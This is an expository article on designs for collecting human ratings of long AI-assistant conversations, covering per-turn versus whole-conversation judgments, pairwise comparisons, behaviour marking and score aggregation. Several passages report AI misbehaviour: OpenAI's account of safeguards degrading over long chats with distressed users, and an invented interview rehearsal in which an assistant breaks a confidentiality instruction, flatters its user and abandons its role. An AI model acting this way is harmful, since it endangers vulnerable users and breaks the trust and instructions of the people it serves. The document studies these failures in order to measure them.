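# Collecting reliable human judgments on long conversations with AI assistants

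## What a judgment of a long conversation is, and why few are collected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that exchange messages with a person for as long as the person likes. Their developers need to know how good the replies are, but much of what people ask for, such as advice, an explanation or help with a difficult letter, has no answer key. So developers pay people to read replies and say which are better, and they use such judgments both to train the assistant and to test it. Most of these judgments concern a single reply. A judgment of a long conversation assesses how well the assistant did across the whole conversation, which may include dozens of messages on each side. Researchers and developers collect far fewer of these.

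A turn is one message by one speaker. An exchange is a user's message and the reply to it, so a conversation of 40 exchanges has 80 turns. Some researchers, however, use "turn" to mean an exchange. A rater can give a turn-level score to one reply, with some or all of the earlier conversation in view, or a conversation-level score to the whole conversation. Instead of scoring, a rater can make a pairwise comparison, picking the better of two replies or two conversations. A participant rating comes from the person who held the conversation, and a reader rating comes from someone who only reads the transcript.

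### How a choice between replies trains an assistant

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Finally, they score the assistant's replies with the reward model and adjust the assistant towards replies that score well. Developers ask for preferences because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred reply may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the one it is compared with.

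The reward model gives each reply a number, r. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the choices people make:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If reply A's score is 1 higher than reply B's, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, which makes it awkward for long conversations.

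Tests of models use similar labels. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an open platform where users talk with two models and vote for the one they prefer. The platform had received around 240,000 votes by January 2024. A vote can cover a conversation of several turns, but it doesn't show which exchange decided the user's choice.

### Collecting preferences over several turns

When a conversation has more than one exchange, developers have to decide which replies the rater will judge. According to Lambert, they normally ask for a preference on the final reply only, with the earlier conversation as context. Sometimes they ask for one at every reply instead, and the chosen reply continues the conversation.

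*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an NVIDIA dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, in which raters judged only the final reply. They saw at most 2,000 words of earlier conversation, 3.5 turns on average, and compared two candidates for the last reply. The earlier conversation was partly artificial, because the team took the users' messages from real ChatGPT logs but replaced ChatGPT's replies with replies from other models.

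Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked for a judgment at every reply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), paid workers wrote to the model, saw two possible replies, picked the one to continue with, and wrote their next message. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons. To compare two models, Anthropic had workers chat with both at once and recorded whose reply they preferred at each turn. Lambert notes that the interface also let workers rate the conversation as a whole, but the preference data consisted of the choices between replies.

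Meta used much the same procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators compared replies at each turn of dialogues that averaged 3.8 turns, and the developers then split each dialogue into one training example per turn.

Asking for a judgment at every reply takes more organising because the model has to answer live. In practice, the person who writes the messages must also judge the replies. Lambert lists whether this is wise as an open question, since people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them.

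### A conversation of 40 exchanges

An invented example shows what both procedures miss. A woman is preparing for a job interview. In exchange 1 she asks the assistant to play a sceptical interviewer and to stay in the role until she types "stop". In exchange 2 she tells it never to mention her hospital project, which is confidential. The rehearsal goes well. In exchange 9 the assistant, as interviewer, mentions that the job involves no travel, but in exchange 22 it asks how she would cope with travelling three days a week. Around exchange 25 it starts to praise her answers. In exchange 29 it offers her a persuasive model answer built around the hospital project. She still hasn't typed "stop" when, in exchange 40, she tries out her closing statement and the assistant tells her it is strong and supplies a smoother version.

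The assistant has contradicted itself, stopped following an early instruction and gradually abandoned its role, even though each of these replies looks acceptable on its own.

A reader who has only exchange 40 cannot detect any of these three failures. To find the contradiction, the reader has to compare exchange 22 with exchange 9, and to find the dropped instruction, exchange 29 with exchange 2. Exchange 40 does show the assistant coaching, but that is normally fine, and only exchange 1 shows that the assistant has slipped out of its role. Giving the reader the last ten exchanges would not help with any of the three. These are cross-turn failures, which a reader can see only by comparing turns.

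Suppose a developer collects a preference on the final reply in an 80-message conversation. The rater compares two rewrites of a closing statement and picks the better one. Even a rater who reads all 80 messages carefully can't record what they noticed about the rest of the conversation, because the question was only about the rewrites.

Collecting a preference at every reply works somewhat better. If one of the two candidates in exchange 29 does not mention the hospital project, and the worker still remembers exchange 2, the worker can choose that candidate. If both candidates mention the project, the choice cannot record the fault. The slide out of role can also go unrecorded, because both candidates at any given point may be a little too friendly. In the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same amount to r(A) and r(B) does not change the predicted choice. Two candidates for the same turn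 share the same history, so comparing them gives the reward model no information about how good that history is. Counting wins does not help either, because every exchange has a winner by construction, and a ruined rehearsal contains 40 winning replies just as a good one does.

Another difficulty is that the worth of a reply can depend on what comes after it (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*). Suppose a user asks something that the assistant lacks the information to answer well, and one candidate reply answers anyway while the other asks for details. Asking may well be better, but a rater who has to choose on the spot cannot know, because the rater has not seen how the user responds or what the assistant does with the response. The paper's remedy is to compare two finished conversations that start from the same point.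 Training on such comparisons beat single-turn methods in simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, but a language model supplied the preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people would make these comparisons.

*InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human preferences for both single turns and whole conversations.

### Why anyone wants them

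A more serious example than the interview comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement published on 26 August about people in acute distress. The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period may eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on the problem, but gave no figures for how often this happened or after how many messages. The statement describes the systems of August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model.

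Even so, it is a developer's own account of a fault that a short test would miss. The fault differs from the ones in the interview because a reader who saw only the late, harmful reply might recognise it as harmful straight away. But someone has to have the long conversation to reach that reply. So a developer has two reasons to look at long conversations. Some faults show only when a reader compares turns, and others are plain in a single reply but tend to appear late.

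### How long is "long"?

Researchers use the word "long" for very different things. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, commissioned "long dialogues" from script writers. These dialogues average 11.29 turns, or fewer than six exchanges. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had students talk with chatbots for an average of 30.3 turns, or about 15 exchanges.

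Real sessions can be much longer than either. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067, and one participant's median was 196. These 19 people are not typical users, but they are close to the users OpenAI was writing about, and a finding about six exchanges may not apply to them.

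A conversation's length in words is separate from its number of turns. The raters of the scripted "long dialogues" had an average of 560 characters of history to read, perhaps a hundred words. NVIDIA's raters had about 2,600 characters, in only 3.5 turns of context. A user who pastes in a contract can make a conversation long with one message, which strains a rater's memory differently than 40 short exchanges do. Reply length, the size of a single answer, is separate from both.

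### Why there are so few

One reason few judgments are collected is that most conversations with assistants are short. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted the assistant replies that users went on to answer in two collections of real English-language conversations. The mean was 6.9 per conversation in ShareChat, whose users had chosen to publish their conversations, and 3.3 in WildChat. These counts leave out any final reply that the user did not answer. A developer who samples at random from logs like these will get mostly short conversations, and has to search for long ones or pay people to produce them.

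Paying people to judge even short conversations is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes human evaluation as the most reliable approach overall, but also as costly, slow and so inconsistent that the same annotator may give different scores depending on mood. Each label costs more when workers judge a long conversation as a whole. Judging 40 exchanges reply by reply produces 40 comparisons, while judging the whole conversation produces one score, and a pairwise comparison requires the worker to read a second conversation first.

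Researchers often keep conversations short to limit the work for raters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual raters' preferences, admitted only conversations of 3 to 5 turns to spare raters excessive cognitive load. Asking for detailed labels on each turn can also shorten the conversations that a researcher hopes to study. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) set a minimum of five exchanges and no maximum, but only 38 of its 200 conversations went past six. Participants talked with a model about emotional subjects and then went back over every exchange. For each one, they checked their record of their own mood, answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour, wrote the reply they would have liked, and compared three versions of the reply. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the short conversations directly to this work.

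For conversations that already exist, the obstacle is reading time. The logs that Moore and colleagues gathered contain 391,562 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 14 hours to read the longest conversation and more than a thousand hours to read the whole collection. The team used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model and the human checkers judged one message at a time, with the three messages before it for context. In the interview rehearsal, someone judging exchange 29 this way would not see exchange 2.

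## Choosing what to score: single turns, whole conversations or pairs

Before hiring raters to compare a new version of an assistant with the old one, a developer has to decide whether each rater will see one version or both, and whether they will judge every reply or the whole conversation once it is over. These choices give four basic designs, and the design affects which faults the raters can find.

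### What the rater does

To score one model turn by turn, the rater chats with it and marks each reply as it arrives, for example by ticking a box if the reply was interesting. To score the whole conversation, the rater chats with the model in the same way but gives a single rating at the end, usually from 1 to 5 (called a Likert rating).

With two models and a choice at each turn, the rater picks the better of two replies, one from each model, and both models continue the conversation from the chosen reply. Anthropic and Meta used roughly this procedure. With two models and a conversation-level choice, the rater reads two finished conversations, one with each model, and picks the better assistant. Other people usually held those conversations, so this design collects ratings from readers, while the other three collect them from participants.

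Self-chat is a cheaper variant of the last design. Each model plays both the user and the assistant, and people only read and compare the conversations.

### Comparing two whole conversations

Li, Weston and Roller developed the whole-conversation comparison at Facebook (*ACUTE-EVAL*, 2019) because they were unhappy with the two usual methods. Comparing single replies can't show that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Ratings from 1 to 5 cover the whole conversation, but raters use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the first chatbot a rater scores affects that rater's scores for later ones.

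In Acute-Eval, the rater sees two conversations side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and the human partners' messages in grey to focus attention on the chatbots. The rater answers one question with two possible answers, and the researchers encourage a short written reason. This method lets researchers compare a new model's conversations with old transcripts without running the old model again. They can also catch careless raters by including a pair with an obvious right answer, which is harder to do with 1-to-5 ratings.

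The wording of the question matters. Li and her colleagues tried 13 wordings, each with about 20 raters, on pairs of conversations where one speaker was human and the other was a weak chatbot. When raters had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when they had to say which speaker was more boring to talk to. But every rater in a given task judged the same hand-picked pair, and with about 20 raters the gap is three or four people.

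Li and colleagues describe their method as more sensitive than 1-to-5 ratings, meaning that it more often finds a statistically significant difference between two models. Their evidence is mixed. In chats about encyclopedia topics, comparisons separated eight pairs of speakers and ratings separated six. For small talk, earlier papers had published 1-to-5 ratings of engagingness for nine pairs. Those ratings separated five pairs, comparisons of conversations with people separated only three, and comparisons of self-chats separated all nine.

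Self-chat also produced the study's clearest error, placing Hugging Face's chatbot last of seven because its self-chats quickly broke down, although it came fourth when it talked with people. Li and colleagues therefore recommend self-chat for early experiments only. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) likewise describes using self-chats to choose between intermediate versions and conversations with people for the final evaluation. Self-chat is also less suited to testing for the faults discussed here, since a model talking to itself has no real user whose instructions it could forget.

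### Five designs on the same chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried all four designs and self-chat on the same four chatbots. Paid workers played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!" and chatted until each side had written six messages. In the one-model designs, the same workers marked each reply and gave 1-to-5 ratings at the end.

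The chatbots were close relatives. The main one, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers compared it with three others:

- the same model without a rule that forced it to write longer replies (the length comparison)
- a much smaller version with 90 million parameters (the size comparison)
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue (the fine-tuning comparison).

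Workers chose which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The researchers expected the main model to be better in every comparison, so they took a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive design. The table gives those win rates.

| Comparison | Question | Two models, each turn | Two whole conversations | Two self-chats | One model, each turn | One model, final rating |
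|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length | Interest | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Size | Interest | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
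| Fine-tuning | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | Interest | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

No design is best for every comparison. In the fine-tuning comparison, workers who chose a reply at each turn favoured the main model on humanness 93% of the time, while readers of whole conversations favoured it 54% of the time. In the size comparison, choosing at each turn gave the lowest figure on humanness, 54%, while comparing whole conversations gave 61% and the final 1-to-5 rating gave 66%.

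The 93% is partly due to how the researchers counted. They ignored the chatbots' first replies and gave each conversation to whichever model won more of the remaining five turns. This enlarges a lead. If turns are independent, a model that wins 60% of them will win about 68% of five-turn conversations. The main model won 84% of those turns, or 81% with the first turn included. Both figures are far above 54%, so the fine-tuning result does not depend on the counting method. The size result is less certain because each per-turn figure comes from about 39 conversations on average. That gives a standard error of around 8 percentage points, as large as many of the gaps in those three rows.

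### Why the designs disagree

For the fine-tuning comparison, Smith and colleagues suggest that the untrained model's replies often made little sense in context. Someone in the middle of a conversation notices immediately when a reply ignores what they just said, but a reader skimming two transcripts may not. The workers' written reasons fit this explanation, since those who chose the main model often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts".

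Choosing at each turn and comparing whole conversations differ not only in what is judged but also in who judges, since participants do the first and readers do the second. The final 1-to-5 ratings help to separate these differences because participants gave them to whole conversations. In those ratings, participants favoured the main model on humanness 73% of the time. Part of the gap between 93% and 54% therefore probably comes from who judged, rather than from whether they judged turns or conversations. However, the participants had just marked every reply, which may have sharpened their final ratings.

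In the length comparison, both two-model designs did much better than the one-model designs. The researchers attribute this to differences in length being obvious when two texts are side by side and easy to overlook otherwise. A high win rate here shows that workers preferred longer replies when they could see the difference. A developer might regard that preference as a bias to remove, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a better measurement.

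For the size comparison, they hypothesize that slight differences become visible only over a whole conversation, but they say testing this would require many more pairs of models. They also tried mixing the two-model designs, with one per-turn choice for every five comparisons of self-chats. The mixture gave 65% on humanness in the fine-tuning comparison, recovering only a little of the per-turn design's advantage.

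Unlike a final verdict, per-turn choices show where in the conversation a difference appears. In the fine-tuning comparison, the main model's win rate on humanness rose from 69% at the first reply to 90% at the third. In the size comparison, the same model lost the first turn badly, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small model did. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which participants chose between a language model's reply and a human's at each of 23 turns. The share who preferred the model's reply was 5% at turn 12 and 68% at turn 19, with no significant trend over the conversation, so a researcher who tested only one of those turns could have concluded that people preferred the human's replies or that they preferred the model's.

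### Hours and repeatability

Choosing at each turn took an average of 5.73 worker-hours for each pair of models and each question, and comparing whole conversations took 6.03. The one-model designs took 4.39 hours per model, but that figure covers the marks on each reply, the final ratings and all three questions at once. Comparing two models on all three questions therefore took about 17 or 18 hours with the two-model designs and about 9 with the one-model designs. These totals don't show how long each design would take to reach statistical significance. The researchers estimated that separately, and the results roughly followed the win rates, so the quickest design again depended on which models they compared.

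The cost of comparing whole conversations also depends on how often a developer reuses them. Twenty conversations with each of two models can make up to 400 pairs, so the developer can collect many judgments without paying for more conversations. But the result then depends on only 20 conversations per model, which may not be typical.

To measure repeatability, Smith and colleagues divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes' work and calculated how much the win rate varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for comparisons of self-chats, 8 to 11 for choices at each turn, 12 to 14 for marks on one model's replies and 14 to 16 for final ratings. They conclude that the final rating is the less attractive option, although it did best in the size comparison. Awarding each conversation to the model that won more turns, the method that produced the 93%, raised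 the deviation of the per-turn results to between 13 and 24 points.

The one-model scores also depended heavily on the day they were collected, probably because different workers were available, so the researchers tested all four chatbots at the same time. A developer who rates the old assistant in March and the new one in June could easily mistake a change of workers for a change in quality.

### How far six exchanges can be stretched

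Each conversation in this experiment had 12 messages, so comparing two meant reading 24 short messages. Comparing two interview rehearsals of 40 exchanges each would mean reading 160. Readers of long transcripts may skim more and remember less, and participants may forget their own early instructions. Either could change which design works best, so these results may not hold for long sessions.

The chatbots are also several generations old. Choosing at each turn did so well in the fine-tuning comparison because one model's replies often didn't make sense, which is rare with today's assistants. Developers now probably face something closer to the size comparison, where both models were competent, the difference between them was slight, and none of the designs worked well.

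### Marking specific behaviours

Developers can ask raters whether a reply does a particular thing, instead of how good it is. In ABC-Eval, a method from Finch and colleagues, raters read a conversation and answer yes-or-no questions about every chatbot reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user or gets a fact wrong. The score for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it.

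The study covered 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 15 exchanges each. Raters marked 16 behaviours, divided into eight tasks. In a first pilot, each task had four to nine labels, and agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pilot raters said they had too many labels to keep in mind. After the researchers split the tasks up, agreement among the graduate-level raters rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In the main study, raters also had to practise on three conversations with known answers and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the last one.

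Raters agreed more about most of the behaviours than about most of the 1-to-5 ratings or comparisons of whole conversations. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports that agreement in the same pool of raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 for the ratings and from 0.10 to 0.51 for the comparisons, depending on the question.

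More recent work also supports marking behaviours. For *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators looked for 49 signs of unhealthy attachment or harm in conversations with AI companions. The researchers could calculate agreement for 36 of these, with a median of 0.76. The other 13 never appeared in the final data, so the study can't show whether people would agree about them. Agreement scores for rare behaviours also need careful interpretation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a chance-corrected score can be low even when raters give the same answer most of the time.

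Behaviour marks were often more sensitive too. The researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots each measure separated with 32 conversations per chatbot. Marks for self-contradiction separated five pairs. Ratings of consistency from 1 to 5 separated two, whether raters scored each reply or the whole conversation, and whole-conversation comparisons separated one. Marks for factual errors separated all six pairs, while 1-to-5 ratings of informativeness separated four when given per reply and two when given per conversation. Relevance was an exception, since 1-to-5 ratings of each reply separated three pairs and the marks for ignoring the user or going off topic separated two each.

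Whole-conversation comparisons performed worst in this study, separating at most two pairs on any question, although Li and colleagues had recommended them for their sensitivity. Raters in this study answered eight questions about each pair of conversations, could answer "neither", and read conversations more than twice as long as those Smith and colleagues used, any of which could explain the weaker result. If length is the reason, such comparisons would be less useful for long sessions, but the study was not designed to test this.

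Behaviour marking is slow. The final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5 and 4.4 for a comparison. Scoring every reply from 1 to 5 took longer, at 19.9 minutes. Finch and colleagues still think the conversation-level rating may be the best value for measuring overall quality, and they recommend adding behaviour marks to find out what is wrong.

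Raters will also mark only what is on the list. In the interview rehearsal, a rater using ABC-Eval should catch the contradiction about travel, because self-contradiction has its own label. The mention of the hospital project might count as misremembering something the user said. No label covers an interviewer who slowly turns into a coach, so a developer worried about that would have to anticipate the fault and write a label for it.

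### One, two or several models at each turn

Smith and colleagues judged the designs by whether they favoured the model that was supposed to be better, but a developer testing a new assistant doesn't know in advance which model is better. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) didn't assume that they knew. They compared per-turn designs in which workers saw replies from one, two or four models, all built on the older language model GPT-2, in conversations of at least ten turns. Some workers had to pick the best reply, while others could tick every acceptable reply, or none.

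The researchers first calculated that, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two models, they would need 196 turns if workers picked the better of two replies and 667 if workers ticked the acceptable ones. Picking needs fewer turns because it forces a decision, but forcing a decision can also exaggerate the gap. One model beat another by 62% to 38% when workers had to pick. When they could tick both or neither, they accepted its replies 58% of the time and the other model's 48% of the time. Ticking also showed how often both models failed (3 to 9% of turns).

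Showing workers one model at a time worked badly. They accepted between 83% and 94% of replies, and the smallest model ranked first, although it had lost to a larger version of the same model when workers saw the two together. Liu and colleagues point out that when a worker accepts every reply, nobody can tell whether the model is good or the worker is lazy. With only 11 to 13 conversations per model here, the ranking means little, but it shows that such a test can easily mislead.

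Showing four models together saved work. Testing every pair separately would have taken six experiments, or about 4,000 turns in which workers ticked replies, while one four-way test needed an estimated 445. The researchers collected about 900, and the same model came first as in the two-model tests. But the gaps between models were smaller, at 5 to 8 points compared with 10 to 12 for the same pairs in two-model tests. Position on the screen also affected the results. With two replies, workers selected the first 55% of the time and the second 49%. Showing replies in random order keeps this effect from favouring one model, but the effect still adds noise.

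When several models take part in a conversation, they need a common history. In *FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023), students chatted with five chatbots at once and picked the best reply at each turn, and all five chatbots continued from that reply. The scores correlated at 0.99 with separate 1-to-5 ratings for Chinese chatbots. When each chatbot kept its own history instead, the correlation fell to 0.88. The student's next message responded to the chosen reply, so it didn't fit well with the histories of chatbots that had given a different one, and whichever chatbot won the first turn was more likely to win later ones.

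A common history makes cross-turn failures much harder to find, because no model writes all the replies in a conversation. Suppose one model writes the remark in exchange 9 that the job involves no travel, and another model asks about travel in exchange 22. The conversation contains a contradiction, but neither model has contradicted itself. A model that would gradually slip out of its role also gets pulled back whenever the rater picks another model's reply. Per-turn choices therefore measure how well a model continues a conversation that it only partly wrote. They can still reveal weaknesses that take a few exchanges to appear. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce their full ranking from conversations of only one or two turns, because some chatbots were good at single replies but poor at keeping a conversation going.

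*TurnWise* (2026) instead compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent request made in a single message. If the reply from the conversation wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model perform worse. Unlike the other designs, this separates the effect of the conversation from the model's general ability. But it judges only one reply at a time, so it would not count contradictions earlier in the conversation.

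### Matching the design to the fault

There is a good case for scoring long conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. The raters for *InterMT* scored single turns first and then the whole conversation, and the researchers found that a conversation could drift in style and leave out important steps even when its individual replies scored highly. Another way to combine the two is to ask for the location of a flaw along with the overall verdict. In *RankJudge* (2026), an AI judge compares two conversations, one of which contains a single flawed reply, and has to name both the better conversation and the round with the flaw. A developer could ask human readers to do the same, which would make their choice more informative and easier to check.

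The table below shows what each design can be expected to find. Most of the evidence comes from conversations of 6 to 15 exchanges. None of these experiments directly tested forgotten instructions or gradual drift, so those entries are inferences from how the designs work.

| Design | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each reply marked | Replies that are poor in themselves, and where they occur | Small differences between models; changes hidden by a different set of workers |
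| One model, one final rating | The overall impression, sometimes including slight differences in quality | Which exchange caused the problem; differences smaller than the variation between raters |
| Two models, a choice at each turn | Replies that don't fit what the user just said; the point where one model pulls ahead | One model's own contradictions and drift; faults that both replies share |
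| Several models, a choice at each turn | A ranking of many models from fewer turns | The same faults as with two models; small gaps, which shrink further |
| Two whole conversations compared | Patterns across many replies, such as length or repetition | Which reply was at fault; odd replies that a reader skims past; faults that both conversations share |
| Two self-chats compared | Similar patterns, at lower cost, early in development | Forgotten user instructions; the true quality of a model that breaks down only when alone |
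| Specific behaviours marked in each reply | Named faults and how often they occur, including self-contradiction | Anything not on the list, such as a gradual change of role |
| A reply in conversation compared with the same model's single-message reply | Whether the conversation makes the model's replies worse | Contradictions and forgotten instructions in earlier replies |

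## Turning scores of single turns into a score for the conversation

A developer who has a score for every reply still needs one score per conversation to rank two assistants or to decide which conversations someone should read. Developers usually average the reply scores, which can give a bad conversation a very good score.

Suppose a rater scores twenty replies from 1 to 5. Nineteen get a 5, but the twelfth gets a 1 because it contains dangerous medical advice. The mean score is 4.8, the lowest is 1, the last is 5, and the mean of the lowest and the last is 3. The table shows these scores and also covers two more rules and two variations on the conversation. Under the majority rule, a conversation passes if more than half of its replies score at least 4. The rising-weights rule takes an average in which the first reply counts once, the second twice, and so on, up to twenty times for the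 last.

| Rule | One bad reply, the 12th | One bad reply, the 20th | Five bad replies, the 8th to 12th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of replies | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rising weights | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Last reply | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Worst and last, averaged | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Taking the mean lets nineteen good replies almost cancel out the dangerous one. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it gives a conversation with one bad reply the same score as a conversation with five.

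### What the average leaves out

Scores of single turns may miss failures that span several turns. In the interview rehearsal, a rater who sees only the last few messages might give all 40 replies a 4 or a 5, and every rule in the table would then produce a high score. *DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison by Mehri and Eskenazi in which chatbots scored higher than people on turn-level qualities such as interestingness, but far lower on the coherence and likability of whole dialogues. The paper's remedy is a model that scores the dialogue as a whole, trained partly by shuffling one speaker's messages and teaching it to score the original order higher. Shuffling would not change the average if a rater scored each message in isolation.

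The average also becomes less sensitive as conversations grow. One score of 1 among 5s gives a mean of 4.2 in a conversation of five replies and 4.9 in one of forty. *ToolTurns* (2026) describes this problem in a test of simulated users, which are language models playing the user's part. One version checked the simulated user's messages and rewrote the faulty ones. Across 322 dialogues, it scored an average of only 0.009 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the version without rewriting. *ToolTurns* doesn't present this as evidence that rewriting works, since most messages were unchanged and any improvement would barely change the average. The averages also hid a larger difference between two of the models used to simulate users. Their scores were almost equal, but 43% of one model's messages contained no name or other specific reference, compared with 19% of the other's.

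### Taking the lowest score

Some evidence suggests that people judge a conversation by its worst reply. In *MT-Bench-101* (2024), GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10 in conversations of about three exchanges, and five experts gave 100 of the conversations an overall score. GPT-4's lowest score for a conversation agreed with the experts 87% of the time, and its mean score agreed 75% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. However, they were judging whether the replies met the requirements of a set task, and a single bad reply can easily make the whole task a failure.

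Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Engagement*, found the reverse when they asked how engaging a conversation was. They took 50 typed conversations, half between two people and half between a person and a chatbot, which the participants had already rated as wholes. Five other people then rated each of the 297 replies, seeing only the message before it. The mean of these ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the conversation's rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.72 for the highest-rated reply and 0.49 for the lowest, so an engaging conversation can evidently contain a dull reply. The 0.85 is probably inflated, because the sample mixed human partners with the weak chatbots of the time, and some of the differences in quality were very large.

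The two results are compatible if the right rule depends on the question. Letting one reply determine the conversation's score makes sense when checking for failures, but not when asking whether the chat was enjoyable.

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) used GPT-4 to score about 123,000 turns in 10,000 artificial dialogues. They favoured using the minimum turn score as the score for the whole dialogue because they thought it unreasonable to call a dialogue good if it contained a critical error. Under that rule, most of the dialogues scored 2, although GPT-4 had given 81% of the turns a high score and only 8% a 2. Each dialogue had about twelve scored turns, so if the 2s fell at random, about two thirds of the dialogues would contain at least one. In dialogues with forty scored turns, the figure would be 97%, and the minimum would hardly distinguish one dialogue from another.

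Mistaken labels make this worse, because a single false alarm can determine a conversation's minimum score. When human checkers reviewed 200 of GPT-4's assessments, they accepted 86% on average, and most of the errors were reports of problems that didn't exist. Under the minimum rule, even a careful rater who wrongly fails 1% of good replies would fail about a third of flawless 40-reply conversations. Mendonça et al.'s data can't show whether the minimum is the better rule, since nobody rated whole dialogues.

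The choice of rule can change a published score more than the choice of model does. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs many conversation tests in a common format, uses the lowest reply score as the conversation's score by default. On one test of instruction-following, with about three exchanges per conversation, Qwen3-Max scored 82% with averages throughout. Taking the lowest-scoring reply in each conversation reduced this to 69%, and also taking the lowest-scoring instruction within each reply reduced it to 48%. The weaker GLM-5 fell from 53% to 26% and then to 7%. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, so the rule matters more for reporting how often models fail than for choosing between them.

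### Do later replies count for more?

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the same workers marked each of a chatbot's six replies and then rated the conversation. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each reply's mark contributes to predicting the final rating when the other marks are held constant. Marks on later replies generally predicted the final rating better, and the researchers suggest that workers may remember recent turns more strongly.

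The pattern has other possible explanations. The first replies were often greetings, which are weak evidence of a chatbot's quality. Workers may also have rated the last replies to match a judgment they had already made. Six replies are too few to show whether the pattern would hold over forty, where a user might have forgotten the first half.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) also reports that later turns affected overall ratings more, but doesn't give the size of the effect. Some developers now take a turn's position into account when they combine scores. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) reports one total that counts all turns equally and another that treats the first two as a warm-up with their own fixed weight. It recalculates the weights when a conversation ends early, because cutting short a set of weights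 designed for ten turns would give the opening too much influence.

Smith and colleagues cite psychology research from 1946 onwards on how the order of information affects an overall judgment. In the primacy effect, early information shapes the judgment most, and in the recency effect, the latest information does. The recency effect is more prominent when people give their judgment immediately, as most raters of conversations do.

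### The worst moment and the end

The rule that averages the worst and last scores comes from research on how people remember unpleasant experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

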